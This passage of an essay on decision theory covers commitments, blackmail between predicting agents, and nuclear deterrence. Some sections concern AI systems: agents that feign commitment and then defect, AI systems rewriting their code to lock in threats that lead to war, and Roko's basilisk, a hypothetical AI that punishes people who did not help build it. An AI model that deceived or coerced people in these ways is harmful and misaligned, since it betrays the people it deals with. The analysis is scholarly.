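How much an agent gains from such a pretense depends on how well others can detect it. Suppose that with probability q its partner discovers what the agent will really do and responds accordingly, and that otherwise she believes the agent will keep its commitment. In Oesterheld's game, an agent that keeps its commitment gets 3. An agent that only pretends to commit gets 4 if its partner believes it and 1 if she finds out, for an average of 4 − 3q. Pretending is therefore better whenever q is below one third.

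The hitchhiker's position is very different, because by pretending she would risk a loss worth $1,000,000 to save $1,000. She does better to be truly willing to pay than to pretend, even if q is only slightly above 0.1%.

Pretending also becomes less effective as it becomes more common. With the test priced at $7,000, Alice would trust Bobble without checking only if fewer than 7% of its AIs were cheats. Between 7% and 72%, she would do better to pay for the test, and above 72% she would keep her money in the bank. Pretenders would therefore also hurt anyone who really meant to cooperate.

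A timeless agent would make these calculations too. It considers only what depends on its decision, and a partner who judges only by appearances will respond the same way whether or not the agent intends to keep its word. If the agent cares only about its own payoff and expects no later consequences, its best choice under timeless decision theory is to feign commitment convincingly and then defect.

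## Threats and blackmail between agents who predict each other

An agent whose behavior others can predict can make credible promises more easily, but anyone who wants to threaten it can also predict whether it will give in. Schelling's driver could get others to yield only by making a collision certain if they didn't. When both drivers can predict each other, each can work out how the other would respond to a threat, and the outcome depends on which of them adapts to the other.

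### The baron and the countess

Yudkowsky presented a model of blackmail at a workshop in 2010, and a participant retold it as a story. A countess has had an affair with a baron, who now wants money to keep quiet. If she pays, she loses 10 units of value and he gains 10. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100.

A tactic for the baron specifies what he will do if she pays and what he will do if she doesn't, so he has four tactics. The countess has only two, to pay or not to pay. The table gives the baron's result first.

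| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a word | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Keeps quiet | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

For each tactic, the baron works out the countess's best reply, assuming she knows he will use it. Only blackmail earns him anything, so he adopts it. The countess treats his tactic as fixed. Paying will cost her 10 and refusing 100, so she pays.

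Exposure would hurt the baron as much as the countess, but this doesn't protect her, because he never has to carry out a threat that works. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, and she would still pay, as long as he could commit to doing it. One reader objected that this assumes away the hard part, which is making such a commitment credible.

Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron can predict how the countess would respond to each of his tactics and bind himself to the one he likes best. She knows which tactic he chose, and she doesn't make her choice depend on how he chose it. Newcomb's predictor has the same advantage over the agent.

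The baron's advantage does not come from the payoffs. If he had to treat the countess's refusal to pay as fixed, he would lose 100 by blackmailing her and nothing by staying silent, so he would stay silent. When a reader asked what stops her from committing never to pay, the answer was that the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed.

The two can't both have the advantage, since each would have to adapt to a tactic that the other had already fixed. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) illustrates a related limit with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players clap, jump and each land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines two robots playing, each able to read the other's program. If both could predict the other in time, one would always get a match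 and the other would always avoid one, which is impossible. So at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time, even though it can read the other's whole program.

### A move that ruins both players

The baron's advantage can also help both players. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The baron again has four tactics. If he always cooperates, or does the opposite of what the countess does, she defects and he gets 0. If he always defects, she defects too and each gets 1. But if he copies her move, she gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so she cooperates and each gets 3.

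Suppose each player also has a bomb that would destroy them both. The baron can choose any of three replies to each of the countess's three moves, so he has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tactics. (The original story counts nine.) One is to defect if she cooperates and set off his bomb otherwise. The countess must then choose between getting 0 and being destroyed, so she cooperates. The baron gets 5, the most he can get in this game.

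The bomb has lowered the countess's payoff by 3, although nobody has used it. A much weaker bomb would work just as well, since she will accept 0 to avoid anything worse. Ideally, she would respond to the baron's offer to copy her move but not to his threat. Much of the later argument is about whether an agent can do this.

### Blackmailing someone who refuses

In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called mechanical blackmail, in which the blackmailer adapts to the victim. She has information that would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

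When the blackmail letter arrives, the choice seems to be between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay, so the blackmailer knows she can safely target them. Both would buy a device that made them refuse if they could get it before the blackmailer made her prediction.

A functional decision theorist doesn't need the device. She supposes that her decision function outputs "refuse" when she receives such a letter, and concludes that the blackmailer would have foreseen this and never started the program. So she refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone. Timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky described it in 2009, also recommends refusing, because whether the letter arrives depends on the agent's output.

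The blackmailer need not be perfect. Suppose that she always targets people who would pay, and that she mistakenly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. If e is 0.09%, refusing costs $900, so the functional decision theorist refuses even with the letter in her hand. If e is above 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

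Refusing to pay is a good policy against a blackmailer who threatens only people who would pay. But the blackmailer is simply assumed to behave this way, just as the countess is assumed to accept the baron's tactic.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a way to extract money by letter without making a threat. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes to her only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 in response, or if there are termites and she won't pay.

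An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that her house has no termites. But her choice doesn't affect whether the termites are there, so if their probability is p, being someone who pays costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average with no benefit. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse to pay.

### When the threat comes anyway

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what you should do if a highly reliable blackmailer makes a mistake and threatens you even though you are disposed to refuse. The blackmailer demands $1, and exposure would ruin you. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so it doesn't matter that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

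A reader replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse can be in this position. The reader added that if the blackmailer is merely very reliable, people who refuse will be in it so rarely that they still do better overall. Schwarz answered that he had the imperfect blackmailer in mind and that average success across a population is the wrong test.

The size of the demand matters. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Human blackmailers surely make more mistakes than that, so a functional decision theorist would pay them the dollar. She would still have to refuse larger demands, or blackmailers would ask for more. As in the Bomb case, the seemingly absurd advice applies only when the predictor is extraordinarily good.

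Schwarz also points out another way to deter blackmailers. A man with a strong sense of pride might rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit. Under causal decision theory, he should then refuse, because he prefers to, and anyone who knows this has no reason to threaten him. The drawback of this deterrent is that it requires him to care about revenge.

Parfit examined policies of refusal in 1984 and distinguished threats from warnings. Saying that I will do something unless you do as I ask is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is giving a warning, because repossession is in the bank's interest. An owner who resolved to ignore threats and treated this warning as one would lose the house.

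Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to use the bomb. The slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. The man with the bomb then has nothing to gain from threatening him.

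The man with the bomb briefly forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer keeps the coconut, and both die. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. Functional decision theorists would say that keeping the coconut was rational too, as long as such lapses were unlikely enough.

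### Threatening regardless

The man with the bomb got into trouble by accident, but someone might also adopt a policy of making threats whether or not they will work. If the countess can resolve never to pay, the baron can resolve to threaten her anyway. The table shows the outcome for each pair of policies, with the baron's result first.

| | Countess pays if threatened | Countess always refuses |
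|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens only if she would pay | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Baron threatens regardless | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If the baron will adapt to the countess's policy, she should always refuse, but if she will adapt to his, he should threaten regardless. Each wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, both lose 100.

The two positions differ slightly. Once the countess's policy is settled, threatening regardless never earns the baron more than threatening selectively, and he loses 100 if she refuses. He can gain only by influencing which policy she adopts. If he thinks she will adapt with probability p and otherwise refuse, threatening regardless is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above about 91%. This favors the countess, but a sufficiently confident baron may still threaten her, and some other payoffs would make the gamble more attractive.

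In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that even updateless agents have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. If the countess and the baron are both updateless, she can plan for every threat while he plans for every refusal. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he sees no strong reason to think they will bargain in similar enough ways to make compatible demands.

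Gibbard had criticized a similar way of reasoning, in which a player chooses as if the other player will see the choice and respond to it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both reason this way, each concludes that driving straight will make the other swerve, so both drive straight and crash.

Gibbard says the mistake is confusing two meanings of "if". Suppose he has won prizes of $58 and $67 but can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so if he is going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer. But it would be silly to mark $130 just because it is more than $125. Similarly, a driver may be confident that the other driver will predict him correctly, but it doesn't follow that the prediction would have been different if he had chosen differently.

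A timeless decision theorist can agree about the test, because the sum of 58 and 67 doesn't depend on her decision, though an accurate prediction of her choice might. In Chicken, she doesn't know whether the other driver's choice depends on hers. If both drivers run the same computation in symmetrical positions, they crash if it yields "drive on", so she won't choose that. If they run different computations and each expects the other to adapt, the theory doesn't determine which of them is right.

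Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap in 2009, in a list of problems he couldn't solve. His theory worked if the other party's decision depended only on the agent's own choice, as in Newcomb's problem, or if the two were in symmetrical positions, as in a prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners. But he had no general method for cases where each agent decides based on how the other's decision depends on its own. I might cooperate only if you would cooperate only if I would, and so on without end. FairBot stops this regress in the prisoner's dilemma, but two players who want different outcomes still need a way to choose between those outcomes.

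Besides counterfactual mugging, the list included a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four left out and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of this new majority gain. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who have nothing and propose a sixth each. Some other majority can always overturn the current one, so it is unclear what perfectly rational agents should expect one another to do.

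### Commitment races

If the player who doesn't adapt wins, each player gains by committing before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a commitment race. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even if someone created those consequences to manipulate them. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

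An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so who commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on which commits earlier. This gives both a reason to commit before they have thought very carefully, even though both would be better off if they learned more before committing.

Updateless choice makes this problem worse, because adopting it is like making many commitments at once. Someone also has to decide how long an updateless agent thinks before it settles on a policy. If it thinks too little, it may adopt a foolish policy, but with more time it may work out what another agent has committed to and let that influence its choice. Timeless decision theory was supposed to remove the need to commit early, but in this case the timing matters again.

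Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to resist and punish bullies, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, these decisions lock them into a war.

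For example, suppose A and B can each get up to 10, but twice A's share plus B's share can't exceed 20, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.67. If A would rather fight than take less than 6.67, and B would rather fight than take less than 10, each regards the other as the bully and they fight, although either solution would have left both better off.

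People rarely make ruinous threats, but Kokotajlo argues that artificial agents may be different. A person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't really been able to. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

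A possible defense is to avoid finding out what the other side has committed to. In a game of chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see whether the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, so throwing it out can't influence him. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, each still has to guess whether to swerve.

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Dai is less confident that there is a good solution, even in theory, and said he had made little progress on the problem since 2009. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe what a solution should look like, without claiming to have derived one.

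### Threatening a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, restarted the dispute by quoting Yudkowsky's argument about rocks. Yudkowsky considers a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "Nuke", that makes both players lose 100. Nobody would threaten to nuke a rock that always defects, because a rock can't respond to threats. A rational agent can easily act like a rock, so it should do at least as well as one, unless someone is willing to take a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. Yudkowsky concludes that agents should be able to accept offers that benefit both sides but unable to give in to threats.

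The post's answer is that there could be a good reason to nuke the occasional rock. It would show everyone else that turning into a rock is no protection, so they would keep giving in. A threatener who follows this policy is a kind of rock too, and its opponent has to choose between giving in and being nuked.

One reply estimates how common such threateners would have to be for giving in to be the better policy. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each player. If you give in to a threat, you get 2 and the threatener gets 15. A fraction x of your opponents will threaten you whatever your policy is, perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history. The rest make threats only if they predict that you will give in.

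- If you give in, everyone threatens you and you get 2.
- If you refuse, you get 10 × (1 − x) − 100 × x on average.

Refusing is better when x is below 4/55, or about 7.27%. The person who made this calculation would not expect so many natural threateners.

Someone else asked where to count a threatener that expects most people to give in and accepts the occasional disaster. If its policy doesn't depend on yours, it belongs in x along with the products of strange evolution. That could make x much larger, because threatening everyone is profitable when almost everyone gives in.

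With the same payoffs, this threatener gains 5 by threatening instead of cooperating when an opponent gives in, and loses 110 when an opponent refuses but would otherwise have cooperated. If a fraction r of its opponents refuse, threatening everyone is worthwhile only when 5 × (1 − r) exceeds 110 × r, or when r is below about 4.3%. A small minority who refuse can therefore protect everyone, but the first to refuse in a population that gives in may suffer for it.

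Another reply in the same discussion proposes a "Prudent Extorter", which threatens only agents that will give in. It cooperates with agents that would resist a threat but return cooperation, and defects against everyone else. This program never nukes a rock, and two copies of it cooperate. But if it meets a program that threatens everyone, they destroy each other.

Refusing threats is also difficult when you can't tell whether you are facing one. A driver should swerve if a boulder rolls toward his car, since nobody sent it to make him swerve and refusing to swerve won't make boulders less common. This gives threateners a reason to seem as if they, like the boulder, aren't trying to influence him. To decide whether to give in, the driver would need to know why his opponent became inflexible, which the opponent may have hidden.

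### Proposed remedies

Yudkowsky suggests giving in some of the time, but not often enough to make threats profitable. In the $10 ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. If you think $5 each is fair and the other player offers you $4, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player gets $6 when you accept, so they average just under $5 and would have done better to offer you half. If they offer $1, you accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

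The same method works for Chicken. Suppose a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, −1 if only he swerves, 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 2. If that is a fair result, you can swerve 97% of the time when the other driver is committed to going straight. His average is then 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than he would get from the coin toss.

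This would help A and B in their dispute over fairness. If A accepts B's demand for 10 slightly less than two-thirds of the time, B averages just under 6.67 and gains nothing by insisting. They then fight about one time in three instead of every time.

But B can likewise treat A more harshly the further A's idea of fairness is from B's own. The method reduces the damage from a disagreement about fairness but doesn't settle who should give way. It also needs changes if the parties can bargain repeatedly, because someone who opens by demanding $9 and offers an even split only after a refusal would average 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22.

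Another proposal is to make all commitments provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this depend on what the others do. Drivers who had both thrown out their steering wheels could then put them back. The proposal could start new races over the final decisions, and it helps only if the parties accept the waiting period.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, has a different approach, based on safe Pareto improvements. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026) notes that credible commitments could help AI systems cooperate but could also let them lock in incompatible demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, A and B might keep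 their demands but agree to replace any war with a less destructive contest that each is as likely to win as the war.

This has the advantage that A and B don't need to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni thinks existing proposals for limiting the damage from incompatible demands are promising, but sees problems with incentives and with making the commitments credible. For example, if disagreement becomes less harmful, one side may demand more.

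### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat in this literature comes from an agent that doesn't exist. In July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko Mijic argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it was possible but had not worked to create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks into its eyes, because only people who have heard of the AI would be at risk. It relies on several premises:

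- Someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI that is otherwise benevolent, and it will want to have existed sooner.
- It will be able to simulate people from the past and punish the simulations.
- People in the present can predict whether it will do this.
- They care enough about the simulations, or are uncertain enough about whether they are simulations themselves, to work toward creating the AI.

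The AI can't cause anything to happen before it exists, so a causal decision theorist in its position would see no point in punishing anyone. Mijic's argument therefore needs timeless decision theory here. Two timeless agents who understand each other's decisions can cooperate without communicating, and Mijic argued that a later agent could blackmail an earlier one in the same way. If people help because they correctly predict that the AI will punish those who don't, their help depends on what the AI's decision computation outputs. The AI would then have a reason to follow through, much as the hitchhiker has a reason to pay the driver after he rescues her.

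People who will die before the AI can punish them could still fear that it will punish simulations of them. Someone who thinks she might already be in such a simulation could also expect to be punished herself, by the argument from uncertainty. But the simulation would have to be accurate enough to leave her in real doubt about whether she is in it, and the AI may have little information about someone who died long before it existed.

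Yudkowsky reacted angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject on LessWrong for five years. Mijic had reported that someone was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky also worried that some variation of the argument might work. The ban probably attracted more attention than the post would have. According to one later account, Mijic had meant the scenario as an argument against building such an AI.

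Yudkowsky rejected the argument itself, pointing out that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. This objection is incomplete for a timeless decision theorist, who as the hitchhiker would pay the driver even though she gains nothing by paying once she has been rescued. The hitchhiker's case differs because the driver can tell whether she will pay. Yudkowsky also objected that blackmail of this kind would require people to know far more about the future AI than they do.

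Nobody in 2010 could examine the decision computation of an AI that did not exist. Anyone frightened by Mijic's post was responding to a description that would have been the same whatever a future AI turned out to do. Their behavior therefore didn't depend on the AI's output, so punishing them would gain nothing under timeless decision theory either.

The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that we should believe in God because the possible punishment for not believing is infinite. One could equally imagine an AI that punishes everyone who helped build the basilisk. Without a detailed model of either AI, we have little reason to fear one more than the other.

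Finally, people can refuse to respond to these threats. If they won't help no matter how much they are threatened, the AI has no motive to threaten them. The baron could answer a refusal by threatening anyway, because he could show the countess that he was committed before she decided. The AI, however, would have to show its commitment to people who decided before it existed.

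## The comparison with nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can show others what it has committed to, unlike an AI that doesn't exist yet. A government that threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind hopes to prevent the attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliation can't undo it and may do nothing except kill more people. The enemy can work this out in advance, so the threat may deter it only if the government really would retaliate despite having nothing to gain by then.

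Philosophers were arguing about this problem more than thirty years before Yudkowsky wrote his paper, and at least one reached a conclusion very close to his. But nuclear deterrence differs from Newcomb's problem in ways that affect what a timeless agent should do.

### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined a superpower, N, that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, N fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff, so it has to intend to carry out its threat. It also knows that retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

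Kavka called N's position a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes that:

1. it probably has to intend to harm innocent people, should the enemy commit some extremely harmful and unjust offense, in order to prevent that offense;
2. this intention would very likely deter the enemy;
3. the stakes are very large, and weighing up the likely harms strongly favors having the intention;
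4. if the offense happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka argued that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with the principle, accepted by most moral philosophers, that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. We think a man who fails to commit a planned murder only because his victim has a heart attack first is as bad as a murderer. But an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, nobody acts on it.

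He added that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate. Because it is good, it accepts that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and because it is rational, it isn't disposed to act against them. Kavka described the agent as a captive in "the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful agent could form the intention, so a good one might have to corrupt itself to protect its country.

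Kavka thought that few real situations meet all four conditions, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. He noted that writers on strategy often deny that a nuclear bluff has a good chance of working, and hold that a state must really intend to retaliate.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, Kavka published a puzzle that has a similar structure but involves no deaths. As Somers (2010) quotes it in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. If you succeed, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you don't have to drink to keep it.

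By tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make you ill for a day. If you know tonight that you will see it that way, you can't sincerely intend to drink it, so you won't get the money. Kavka thought drinking it could not be rational.

David Gauthier disagreed in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He imagined spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire, the million would be worth the miserable night and the day's illness. But you could get the same million without the miserable night by deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Yudkowsky later argued similarly that an agent should not need a device to make it take one box.

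In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy argues that Gauthier fails to show that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Levy also rejects a related argument, which compares forming the intention to making a promise to oneself.

The puzzle works even with an imperfect mind reader. Wapner (2024) reports estimates that current lie detectors correctly classify 70% to 80% of truthful statements and a similar share of lies. At 70% accuracy, someone who intends to drink passes the test 70% of the time, and a liar passes 30% of the time. A sincere intention is then worth an extra 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000, far more than most people would pay to avoid a day's illness.

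A timeless agent drinks the toxin if the payment depends on what its decision computation will output in the afternoon. That dependence is a further assumption, because the billionaire pays for an intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards the act it foresees. Someone who sincerely intends to drink and then unexpectedly changes her mind still has the million. Countries that try to deter each other are more like the billionaire than the predictor. They can collect evidence of what a leader intends now, but it is much harder to know what she would do after millions of her citizens had died.

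### Gauthier against Lewis

Gauthier defended nuclear retaliation in 1984. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes the problem Gauthier was trying to solve. You lead a superpower and want as little harm as possible to come to anyone. Most of all, you want no attack. If there is one, you would rather not retaliate, since that would only add to the harm. But the enemy can read your character, so you can't bluff, and your only hope of deterring an attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate.

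Gauthier's 1984 theory holds that an intention is rational if forming it has the best expected results, and that an act is rational if it was rational to intend it. On this theory, it is rational to intend to retaliate, and rational to retaliate if the enemy attacks anyway. MacIntosh wrote in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) that Gauthier had perhaps done more than anyone to challenge the idea that it is always rational to maximize one's expected utility.

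In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, accepted nearly everything in Gauthier's paper except the inference that if it is right to intend to retaliate, it is right to retaliate. He held that one should form a sincere intention to retaliate if nothing else will prevent an attack, but should not retaliate if the attack comes anyway and retaliating would be useless. Gauthier called it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he could reach opposite judgments about them without inconsistency. He acknowledged that rightly forming the intention might cause one to wrongly retaliate, which he called the "sad thing".

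Dworkin (1985) wrote in *Nuclear Intentions* that Kavka and Lewis treated making a nuclear threat and carrying it out as separate questions, while he and Gauthier held that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no further justification. Anthony Kenny rejected the threat as well as carrying it out, because he thought it wrong even to form the intention.

Another question is how a person can form an intention she will have no reason to act on. MacIntosh answers that she should first change what she wants. If a leader came to care about carrying out her threats, retaliating would serve her new aims. Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote and replied that if the implanted desire conflicts with everything else she wants, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

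By 1994, Gauthier had changed his mind. If I promise to help you with your harvest in return for your help with mine, and you help me, keeping my promise still leaves me better off than if I had never made it. But if I make a threat and it fails, carrying it out leaves me worse off than if I had never made it. I also learn from the failure that threatening was a mistake. So Gauthier now held that an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. On this view, it is rational to drink the toxin but normally not to carry out a failed threat, so a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat.

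Gauthier admitted that this has a drawback. Suppose exchanging help is worth 8 to me with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while working alone is worth 5. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average. But under the new rule I would not keep the promise if I were unlucky. You can foresee this, so you won't help me, and I get only 5 by working alone.

To recover some of these benefits, Gauthier allowed an agent to judge a policy as a whole. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts can rationally retaliate even when doing so loses money in a particular case, if the policy has left it better off overall. He made an exception for what he called apocalyptic threats, which presumably include the threat of a full nuclear exchange. Carrying out such a threat would bring "utter disaster" on the agent, and no past benefits of the policy can make up for that.

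MacIntosh objects that on Gauthier's new theory, people who want to prevent massive harm can't deter it precisely because they hate harm so much.

### Where timeless decision theory stands

Timeless decision theory is closer to Gauthier's 1984 position than to Lewis's. Suppose the enemy attacks only if it predicts that the leader won't retaliate, and that this prediction depends on the output of her decision computation. When she supposes that she wouldn't retaliate, she must also suppose that the enemy would have been more likely to attack. Lewis could separate his two judgments because he was judging two acts at different times. A timeless agent makes a single choice that determines both how it responds to an attack and what an accurate enemy expects.

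Gauthier's reason for retaliating starts from an intention the agent has already formed, whereas a timeless agent doesn't need one. It would retaliate even if it had never thought about nuclear war before, provided the enemy had correctly worked out what it would do. But if the enemy looks only at the number of missiles, its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's computation, so retaliation has no deterrent value under timeless decision theory, however sincere the agent's earlier intention was.

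Gauthier's 1994 rule falls between causal and updateless reasoning. Someone who followed it would pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, because she is better off than if she had never promised to pay. She would not pay the counterfactual mugger after the coin lands tails, and she would not take the box with the bomb, because in both cases the commitment has left her worse off than if she had made none.

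### What a commitment is worth

Suppose a country faces a 5% chance of attack over some period. A commitment to retaliate would cut this to 1%. The country loses 100 units of value if it is attacked and a further 50 if it retaliates, whether through further fighting, fallout or the deaths of people abroad.

| | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 5% | 1% |
| Cost if attacked | 100 | 150 |
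| Expected cost | 5 | 1.5 |

The commitment is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. This is why a causal decision theorist would want to make it beforehand, and why Lewis thought forming the intention could be right.

Now suppose a warning system may report an attack that isn't happening. The country launches what it believes is retaliation, the other side responds, and the war is a loss of 150. If the chance of this over the same period is f, the commitment is worth 3.5 − 150f. The country is better off without the commitment if f is above 3.5/150, or about 2.3%. With ten serious false alarms in the period, the commitment breaks even if each has about a 0.23% chance of starting a war.

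A commitment that works well also makes warnings less believable, because real attacks become rarer. With a 1% chance of an attack and a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, about 70% of warnings are false.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Weiner (2023), in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, thinks that a different officer would probably have reported an attack and started a nuclear war. Weiner also mentions the hydrogen bombs that a US aircraft accidentally dropped near Goldsboro, North Carolina, which probably should have exploded but did not.

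Decades without nuclear war therefore don't prove that the danger is below 2.3% or any other figure. Weiner suggests that luck may explain much of the record. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* similarly points out that only people whose world avoided a nuclear war are around to comment on its absence.

An agent can reduce this problem by making its commitment depend on better evidence. A country with missile submarines that will survive an attack can wait for nuclear explosions on its territory instead of responding to a radar signal. Under that policy, Petrov's alarm would have been harmless. A country that fears losing all its weapons in the attack has to respond before the missiles land, so it is harder for that country to make a commitment that is both credible and safe.

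### What the enemy can know

Countries cannot simulate each other's leaders. They can study a leader's speeches, military and past decisions, but much of this evidence would look the same whatever she would decide after an attack. For example, a government that had secretly decided never to retaliate would still build missiles, run exercises and issue threats. Such evidence therefore gives a timeless agent little reason to retaliate.

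Deterrence also requires only that the enemy believe the threat. In the example, real willingness to retaliate has an expected loss of 1.5, not counting false alarms. A bluff has an expected loss of 100 times the remaining chance of attack, so it is better if it gets that chance below 1.5%. If a real commitment also carries a 1% chance that a false alarm would start a war, its expected loss rises to 3, and the bluff is better if the remaining chance of attack is below 3%. A timeless agent that understood this would bluff, unless the enemy was good at telling a bluff from a real commitment.

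Lewis thought that a country with a large arsenal hardly needs to bluff. It can intend to launch only counterattacks that would serve some purpose, such as destroying weapons the enemy hasn't fired, and even these would be a terrifying prospect. The enemy also can't rule out that an angry leader would do worse than she planned. US war planners had drawn up "massive attack options", and Lewis hoped nobody intended to use them, but the enemy knew they existed.

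Lewis went further and called the paradoxical version of nuclear deterrence "completely bogus". After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, what weapons the enemy still had or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so she could never know that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance. If Lewis is right, no president would ever face the certainly pointless retaliation that made deterrence look like Newcomb's problem. His argument is persuasive about the first hours of a war. But a leader who isn't certain that retaliation is useless can still expect it to do far more harm than good, which leaves her with almost the same problem.

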